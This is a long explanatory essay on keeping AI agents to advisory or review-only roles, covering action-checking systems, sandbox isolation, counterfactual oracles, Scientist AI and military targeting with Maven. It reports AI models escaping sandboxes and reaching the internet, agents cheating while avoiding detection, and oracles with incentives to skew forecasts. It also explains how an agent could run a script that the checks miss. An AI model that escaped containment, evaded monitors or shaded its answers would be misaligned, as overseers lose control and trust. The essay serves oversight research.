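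Fokou tested the checks without the model, feeding 280 harmful actions straight into them as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent. The default settings blocked 277 of the harmful actions (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate ones. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones (36%). The only difference is that, by default, the trained classifier skips seven types of action, including deleting files and sending email, because it raised too many false alarms about them.

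These figures are probably too favourable. The first version of the rules missed some of the attacks, and Fokou closed the gaps and added 17 danger patterns before getting the published results. The rules might work less well against new attacks, which nobody has adjusted them to catch. The test also included only 50 legitimate actions, so it could have produced no false alarms even if the real rate were as high as about 6%.

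A more important question is whether the design would stop an agent that oversteps without any attacker, as in AuthorizationBench. When Fokou ran the attacks on actual models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused them all, even with no checks in place, so plain attacks are the problem current models already handle best. Deleting a promotional email is normally harmless, and it was wrong in Yue's case only because she had told the agent to wait. The second language model in PARALLAX isn't given the user's messages, so it couldn't have detected the mistake. All three attacks that got past the default settings, including the deletion of a temporary file, were ambiguous in the same way. A fixed rule against deleting mail would have protected Yue's inbox, but only if someone had written it beforehand.

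The checks can also miss a harmful script, because they examine the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. An agent with permission to run programs could write a harmful script, which the checks would treat as saving a file, and then run it. An operator who wants a review-only agent therefore can't let it run code it has written, unless the code runs somewhere it can do no damage.

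Fokou acknowledges that the saved copies can't reverse effects outside the system, such as sent emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services. Fokou recommends that a person approve these actions first, which brings back all the problems of human approval. Refunds fall into this group, as does deleting email held by a provider, since a copy of the files on Yue's Mac mini wouldn't have put the messages back on the server. If the agent only moved them to the trash, as its command suggests, the provider's trash folder would have helped her more than any saved copy.

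### Cutting off the network

*Network isolation* limits what an agent's actions can affect without limiting which actions it can take. A model in training may run code and delete files inside a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, on the assumption that its actions can't affect anything outside.

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is to guarantee that a review-only limit will hold. The company's models escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then paused some training and strengthened its research environment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent privileges and expanded its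 security logs.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach, but an automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That failure helps explain why the run continued for hours after the alert. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

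Stricter rules followed over the next two months. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) on a frontier model. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries to find weaknesses. Under the rules it published on 18 November, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

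Kitson (2026) writes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored version of the web instead of the live internet. This comes close to offline analysis in the ordinary sense. A model can read a page, but if it fills in a form or attacks a server, nothing outside changes. The drawbacks are that the copy goes out of date and that a model can't practise on anything that requires a real website to respond.

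The September incident also shows why isolation and the ability to stop a model need separate tests. The isolation barrier had a hole, and the shutdown that was supposed to back it up didn't work. The new automatic stop is meant to fix this, but it relies on the same kind of mechanism that failed in September, so its value depends on how often OpenAI checks that it still works.

People can also undo isolation by mistake. Axios reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing too, but without escaping, because someone had accidentally given them internet access they weren't supposed to have at that stage.

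### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also use a model only internally instead of releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to do this with all future frontier models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

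Internal-only use reduces some risks by restricting who can give a model instructions. Outsiders can't use an unreleased model to break into computer systems, for example. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical abilities of that kind.

But the restriction doesn't make the model review-only. The same article describes Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. An agent that writes code at an AI developer acts live, and its mistakes could affect the company's products, its security or its next models. The attack on Hugging Face also came from unreleased models, as Mills notes, so keeping them internal did not protect an outside company.

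A model may even have weaker limits when a developer uses it internally than when customers use it. The developer tests the model before release, but staff may start using it earlier and give it broader access to the company's systems. To limit the model to offline analysis, the company would have to restrict what it can do for employees too.

### How limits loosen

Operators usually end a review-only limit gradually and without deciding to, through small changes that each solve a problem. The shop might make the following changes within a few months.

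| Change | Why the shop makes it | What happens to the limit | How the shop could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | The agent can't see some orders, so an employee lends it their login | The agent can now pay refunds | Payments appear under that login when the employee isn't working |
| Added tool | Staff want the agent to email customers | The agent can promise refunds | The list of tools no longer matches the list the shop approved |
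| Shorter hold | Customers complain about waiting | The hold ends before anyone can respond | The logged waiting time is shorter than staff need to cancel |
| Automatic approval | Nearly every recommendation is fine | No person decides | The share of payments that nobody opened rises |

The shared login is the hardest to notice from the records, because the payment provider can't tell the agent from the employee. If the agent always has its own login, any payment made with it is a sign that something is wrong. Cutting back permanent privileges, as OpenAI did in August, also helps, because an agent that gets access for one task and loses it afterwards has fewer permissions to misuse later.

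Shortening a hold can weaken protection more than the new length suggests. With the earlier figures (m of 30 minutes, c of 0.6 and a response time of 35 seconds), cutting the hold from an hour to 20 minutes lowers the chance of preventing harm from 0.52 to 0.29. If the response takes 30 minutes and 35 seconds, the same cut lowers the chance from 0.37 to zero. The shop's settings would still show a hold, and staff might keep relying on it.

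People usually adopt automatic approval for convenience, as many Claude Code users did when they wrote rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Fokou considers a version in which the system learns what a user always approves and stops asking about it. An attacker could exploit that by sending a long series of harmless requests before the harmful one. To test whether people still check what they approve, the shop could occasionally insert a fake refund that is clearly wrong and count how often someone catches it.

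False alarms cause much of this loosening. PARALLAX's strictest settings would refuse about one in three of an agent's legitimate actions, and Fokou warns that people who lose patience with a safety system switch it off, as they did with overzealous antivirus programs. The default settings already interrupt far less often, but they let in three attacks that the strictest settings stop. Users may also overlook a missing safeguard. If they never install the trained classifier, the system runs without it and shows a single warning at the start of the session.

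Testing what an agent can do is more reliable than reading its settings. Each time PARALLAX starts, the model's process tries four things that should be impossible, including writing a file to the host computer and opening a forbidden network connection. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not run. The shop could do the same by having the agent's login attempt a one-cent refund to a test account every morning. If the refund goes through, someone has widened the agent's permissions, and the shop finds out without working out which setting changed. A permission added at noon would go unnoticed until the next morning, so OpenAI's plan to have models probe its boundaries continuously is better where the stakes justify the extra testing.

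PARALLAX also records every proposal and decision in a log that the model can't read or edit. Each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so later tampering can be detected. The shop could use such a log to see whether more actions are going through without a check this month than last month.

Yue could not have predicted the problem from any of these comparisons, because she hadn't loosened any limits. She used the same instruction for the test inbox and the real one, and only the amount of mail changed. An operator who relies on an instruction has to retest it whenever the job gets bigger, using a copy of the real data so that the agent can't damage the original.

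## Is an AI that only gives answers safer than one that acts?

An AI that only gives answers is safer than one that acts, provided the people who use its answers have the time and ability to tell good ones from bad. Most of that advantage disappears when a person or program carries out every answer without checking it. Some answers also do harm as soon as the wrong people read them.

### Tool AI

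Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that only advises. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), his review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, he argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

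Karnofsky defined tools and agents as both calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, and that nearly all software allows this separation. In his view, a tool might misinterpret a question, but there would be no reason to expect it to deceive deliberately.

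Some people objected that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work with the data it has and recommend collecting more. He added that people could later let it skip particular steps of human review, once those steps had proved reliable. But skipping reviews is also how a tool becomes an agent. Each skipped review may be sensible, as when the shop's staff stop opening refund recommendations because nearly all of them are fine.

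Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered that "only make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. The full calculation is too long for anyone to read, so the tool needs a standard for choosing what to show. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs end up, a bleak forecast can score well because it drives the user to despair, which makes it come true. If the standard is how well things turn out, the tool can score higher by telling the user a useful falsehood than by telling the truth.

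Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, and a biologist without a computer couldn't confirm that a proposed DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. He accepted that a system limited to suggestions might still be the best design, but said its builders would still face the hard safety problems.

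I think Yudkowsky is right about systems that know far more than their users, and Karnofsky is closer to right about the refund agent, whose recommendations an employee can check by opening the order. The programming argument is also weaker than it was in 2012 because of language models. Nobody writes a language model's calculation and execution as two separate steps, and a model trained only to predict text can imitate an agent when predicting the text requires it.

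### Scoring an oracle when nobody reads its answer

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the *oracle*, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky distinguished oracles from tools because writers usually imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals, locked in a box. Such a system might use its answers to trick or bribe someone into letting it out.

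But scoring a system for accuracy can be enough to give it an incentive to influence its readers, even if it has no goal of escaping. Suppose the shop asks an oracle every month how many customers will complain, and penalises it by the square of its error. If the staff do nothing, 100 customers will complain. If the forecast is above 80, the staff check every order and only 40 complain.

| Forecast | Complaints if staff read it | Penalty if staff read it | Penalty if nobody reads it |
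|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 81 | 40 | 1,681 | 361 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 100 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

If an oracle is scored on forecasts that the staff read, it does best by answering 80, the highest number that doesn't alarm anyone. It earns a good score by understating a problem the staff could have fixed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove this incentive. It works as follows:

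1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. Hiding an answer, which happens rarely, is an "erasure".
2. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a score of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle on its accuracy.

The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, F is what happens, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. An unread answer can't change F, so the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. If the shop hides one forecast in a hundred, an answer of 80 gets an average penalty of 4 and an answer of 100 gets none. The oracle therefore answers 100, and the staff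 get the warning they need in the other 99 cases.

After such a warning, only 40 customers complain, so the forecast turns out to be wrong, which is what the shop wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that come out false because someone acted on them.

Forecasts can also push events in the direction they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and consumers could see a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no visible forecast therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict, with almost no error, what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecasts, but its forecasts remained wrong whenever people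 read them.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would have done better by predicting 10.5, since the profit would then have been 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is 10.5. Publishing that forecast would have raised the company's profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to choose a self-fulfilling forecast. But its honest forecast still raised the profit from 6 to 7.8, because a published forecast can affect the profit even when the oracle isn't rewarded for that effect.

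The design makes the oracle less useful. In an erased month, the shop gets no warning and all 100 customers complain. The oracle learns only from erasures, and if the shop asks one question a month and one answer in a hundred is erased, it would wait more than eight years on average for each erasure. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check later. For example, a question about whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The shop cannot ask a second oracle when it loses the first answer, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which staff read the second one's forecast.

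*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the system's answers are erased only in the world model it uses for planning. Users would never lose an answer, but they would depend on that model being right about a world without the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A refund agent that can only answer "pay" or "refuse" comes close, and its answers are too short to contain a persuasive argument. But several short answers can combine into a dangerous message. Two oracles limited to 5 bits each can jointly pick one of 1,024 messages, so Armstrong and O'Rourke would have the operator check and score each answer before asking for the next. A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own answers come true, for instance by naming a share that investors then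 rush to buy.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues revived the idea of an AI that only gives answers, calling it Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to check actions that AI agents propose. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen if it didn't exist, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

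Current models learn by imitating people and by earning rewards for results. The main argument from Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues is that either method can produce goals that nobody intended, such as self-preservation. Isolating such a model leaves those goals in place. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build an alternative. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

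The 2025 paper contains no equations, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical argument for the part of the system that makes predictions in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor's training data would separate what people say from what is true. "An engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" would be recorded as a fact about the engineer, and the predictor would estimate the probability that the bridge is safe. Text in which people lie or scheme would then be evidence about those people, so the predictor should be less likely to copy them.

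Training would use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The finished system would also estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withhold any answer that would raise them by more than a set amount.

The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

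chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor could cause the harms they have in mind only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely by accident. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

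Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, which leaves out most of the mistakes an ordinary business worries about. A single wrong refund can happen without a coordinated pattern of errors, so their result doesn't show how often such mistakes would occur.

One objection is that training could produce a hidden goal inside the predictor even though nothing rewards it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor would have to make consistent errors on safety questions to pursue that goal, and that training penalises errors. They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved how to find out what a model knows but does not express. They also specify what labelling the training data must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it, and that algorithm may be the hardest part to build.

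The ban on rewarding consequences could be difficult for a business to follow, because it rules out choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they performed after release. A company that sold predictions would soon learn which version its customers preferred, and would have to ignore that when choosing the next version.

People can also build an agent out of a predictor by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again, as the 2025 paper explains. The 2026 paper's argument does not cover the safety of agents built this way. *AI Safety* (2026) considers using the predictor to check an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends adding independent verification and operational controls. In that role the predictor is a blocking monitor, and its value depends on c, the share of dangerous actions it recognises,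 which can be low even if the predictor is honest.

### Why tools turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that few people will stay content with AI tools that only give answers, and that agents will outcompete these tools because the person who approves each answer becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a shop's agent takes 10 seconds to prepare a refund and an employee takes 30 seconds to check it. Without the check, refunds would go out four times as fast. If a better model prepares them in one second, removing the check makes the process 31 times as fast. As models get faster, keeping a person involved slows the process by a larger factor.

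People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked from moves the computer suggested. According to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen sees similar pressure on the pilots who oversee military drones.

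Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers. An agent can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or think for longer, while a pure tool has to work with what it receives. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool by only answering, so with enough experience the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This argument about performance is sound, but it doesn't show that the extra performance is worth the extra risk.

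Coding tools have so far moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on several plans, although Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as working in tool mode by default. Developers do sometimes give up performance for safety, as OpenAI did when it took its frontier models off the live internet during training, but it did so only after its models had broken out twice. This fits Branwen's view that law and fear of disaster can slow the move to agents without ending the pressure to make it.

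### Answers that persuade

An AI that can't act can still change what its readers do. Branwen notes that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. There is some evidence that a determined talker can persuade even someone who expects the attempt. In informal games, one person played an AI locked in a box and another played its guard, and Armstrong and O'Rourke report that the "AI" persuaded the guard to release it surprisingly often. But people played both parts, so the games are weak evidence of how persuasive any actual model is.

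Flattery is a more ordinary danger. Training that rewards answers people like can teach a model to agree with its users, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. Restricting the model to giving answers doesn't prevent this harm, because the answers cause it.

An operator can make an AI less able to sway its reviewers by hiding its arguments from them, as Anthropic does when it hides an agent's explanations from the classifier that checks its actions. But human reviewers shouldn't get less information overall, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did worst when they had only a short description. So the shop should show its staff the order history and refund rules directly from its own records, and leave out the agent's argument for paying the refund.

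### The PHP flaws

An AI's answer can be dangerous because it is correct, as when it identifies a software flaw. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

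Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

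Finding a flaw in software requires only reading code, so a model limited to offline analysis could do it. Defenders can use that information to repair the flaw, but attackers can also use it to break in, and nobody can take it back once it leaks. Restricting the model's actions makes no difference here, because the model doesn't need to take any.

The audits were probably still worth doing, because the flaws were already in the code and attackers with similar models might have found them first. The report needed protection from the discovery until most sites had installed the fixes. An organisation that runs such audits should therefore limit who can read the findings and have a fix ready before sharing them more widely.

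Making the model more honest wouldn't stop attackers from using its answers, since a more accurate answer is also more useful to them. Scientist AI's check on harmful answers might help, but a defender and an attacker can submit the same code and ask the same question. To treat them differently, the system would need reliable information about who is asking, which it can't get from the code.

### When someone carries out the answer

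Requiring a person to carry out each answer protects best against plans that are obviously bad. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a person reading both would immediately reject it.

Most bad plans are harder to recognise. If an AI recommends 100 harmful actions, reviewers as good as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the best screen would let about 24 through, and reviewers as good as Anthropic's testers would let through about 86. A program that carries out every recommendation would let all 100 through, as fast as if the AI had acted itself, even though the AI still only gives answers.

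Sometimes no single user can tell that a system's advice is bad. Drivers are free to refuse the routes Google Maps suggests, but so many follow them that the traffic changes. Branwen notes that when every driver takes the route that looks fastest, everyone's journey can become slower. A driver couldn't tell that the advice was bad without knowing what all the others were about to do.

If a program carries out the answers, an operator can still restrict which answers the program accepts, log them and switch the program off. These protections are useful, but an operator can put the same ones around an agent, as Fokou did with PARALLAX. Any safety in the answering system itself comes from its training. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a predictor trained without any reward for consequences would keep that safety even when a program acts on its answers. An ordinary model in review-only mode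 lacks it, because the same model, with the same training, works as an agent elsewhere. For the models companies use today, the benefit of asking only for answers therefore depends almost entirely on how carefully someone checks each answer before acting on it.

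## What happens when people act on an AI's analysis within minutes?

People who act on an AI's analysis within minutes still make the final decision, but they may have too little time to check the evidence behind it. The US military relied on AI analysis at this speed when it attacked Iran in 2026. On the first day, the military bombed a school, using data that was about a decade old. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at newer evidence.

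### How Maven works

A *decision support system* recommends an action that a person then orders or carries out. One example is the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that helps the US military choose and attack targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current Maven system at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, then proposes a direction of attack and the munitions to use. A commander can pick a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen. Maven is therefore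 similar to the shop agent whose staff click "approve", although people still have to launch the weapon.

Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role conflict. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't recommend targets itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

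Maven speeds up a process that involves many people. Defense One gives six steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches the targets with available munitions.
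4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units.

Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, but far fewer people may be involved than before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

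CSET suggests that similar tools could also shorten the 72 hours the military has traditionally taken to plan each day's air missions. That schedule gives planners three days to notice a mistake. If software cuts the planning to a few hours, they lose most of that time unless the military adds a delay before the missions.

### What officials and journalists say about Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. On 8 April the White House put the US total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

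On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither covers how long a person spends on the final decision. The seconds could refer to gathering and sorting data, which would leave more time for judgment, or to the whole process, which would leave almost none.

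Some of the press accounts come from anonymous sources inside the military. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on such sources.

| Question | Officials on the record | Press accounts and outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Humans, always (Cooper) | Officers supposedly review every target, but approval could become "a mere formality" (Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, in Klare) |
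| How fast is the work? | Seconds instead of hours or days (Cooper) | Minutes instead of hours to prepare lists of proposed targets (Bloomberg's sources, in EconoTimes) |
| What does Maven do? | Combines data and proposes courses of action (Stanley) | Generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage (Defense One) |
| Is there enough time for review? | Cooper's statements don't address this | The time is "exceedingly small" (Steven Feldstein, a former US official, in O'Connor) |

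The accounts in the two columns mostly match on what the software does but differ on the quality of human review, and the officials' statements contain no measurements of that quality. Outside experts have reason to worry because people often defer to an agent's requests in controlled studies, but those studies didn't involve trained targeting staff.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, and the White House's total over 38 days is an average of one every 4.2 minutes. These averages don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because staff can review many targets at once.

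Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the two. If λ is the rate at which reviews finish and W is the average time a review takes, the average number of targets under review at any moment is

N = λW.

If reviews finished at the same rate as the first day's strikes, W would be N times 86.4 seconds.

| Targets under review at once | Average length of a review |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
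| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 500 | 12 hours |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

Depending on staffing, the first day's pace could therefore have allowed anything from a glance at each target to two days of study. If 20 people worked around the clock, with one person per target, they could give each target 29 minutes, while 2,000 people could give each target two days. The Army corps's 20 people also did other targeting work, so they would have had less than 29 minutes per target.

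The military could also have done much of the reviewing before the war, which would make the number of strikes per day even weaker evidence of how much review each target received. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the United States has built up a list of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers would normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

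Even a correct average review time can hide hasty decisions. If staff spent an hour on each of 900 targets and only ten seconds on each of another 100, the average would still be 54 minutes.

Reviews may also have become shorter as the campaign slowed. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had hit most of the targets on their list. Targets that staff add during a war haven't had years of scrutiny. Klare writes that Maven can read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. To show how long people spend on such lists, the military would have to record when each reviewer opens a target's file and approves the target, then publish the shortest times as well as the average.

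### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other death counts range from 156 to 175.

An ongoing US military investigation has preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The school had once belonged to the neighboring Iranian base that US forces were attacking. Officers at US Central Command, which Cooper leads, set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One.

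The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed a war crime, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 26 November.

It is still unclear whether AI contributed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, because a person may have failed to update the record before Maven repeated the mistake and other people accepted it. But Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed sources, and no published finding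 confirms it.

If the preliminary finding is right, a longer review would not have been enough. The record had been wrong for about ten years, leaving plenty of time to correct it. In the prevention formula, D was large, but c, the chance that a reviewer recognises the problem, was low for anyone who read only that record. Ten reviewers reading the same wrong label would have done little better than one. Someone who compared the label with a recent satellite image or public information about the school would have had a much better chance of recognising the error.

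Haste may still have mattered. According to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is true, someone had already detected the general problem, and the military only had to act on the warnings. A system designed to fail closed would not have recommended any target with an expired record until someone rechecked it, instead of issuing a warning that commanders could dismiss.

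Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information, which should catch some errors in the military's own records. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so the same error could return if nobody fixes it there.

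Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military work can speed up such errors. A later check would have come too late for the people at the school, but it could have protected people at other wrongly labelled sites. The United States had struck about 5,500 targets by 11 March, when news of the preliminary finding came out, and struck more than 7,000 others by early April.

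People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators later blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. AI can relieve some of that pressure by sorting data faster, but it adds to the pressure if commanders use the time saved to approve more strikes.

### How far the model is from the weapon

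AI developers have also argued about whether a model is safer if it runs far from the weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon considered a compromise that would have kept Claude in the *cloud* (remote data centres) and off *edge* devices such as drones. Anthropic rejected it, and OpenAI accepted a similar one hours later, according to Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall*. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that the deal collapsed over a separate issue, the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

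OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (first published 28 February 2026) argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment". The reasoning is that a weapon that depends on a distant model stops working when it loses its connection, which an enemy can cut.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a passage from The Atlantic which says that Anthropic saw the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks linking battlefield drones can include cloud data centres. The drones can function on their own, but the military will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as possible.

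The two claims are easier to test if we separate choosing a target from steering towards it. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and a reply from the cloud takes half a second. The drone travels 15 metres before the reply arrives, so it needs its own software to hit a moving vehicle. But a cloud model can choose the vehicle once, before the final approach, and send the drone a short message. After that, the drone may not need the connection.

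The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. By that standard, a system's autonomy depends on whether a person has to act between the choice of target and the attack, regardless of where the model runs.

| Design | Who chooses the target | If the link fails after the choice | Autonomous weapon? |
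|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the drone chooses and steers | The model | The attack continues | Yes |
| A cloud model chooses, and simpler software on the drone steers | The model | The attack continues | Yes |
| A cloud model chooses and steers | The model | The attack probably fails | Yes, while the link works |
| A cloud model recommends, a person approves, and software on the drone steers | The person | The attack continues | No |

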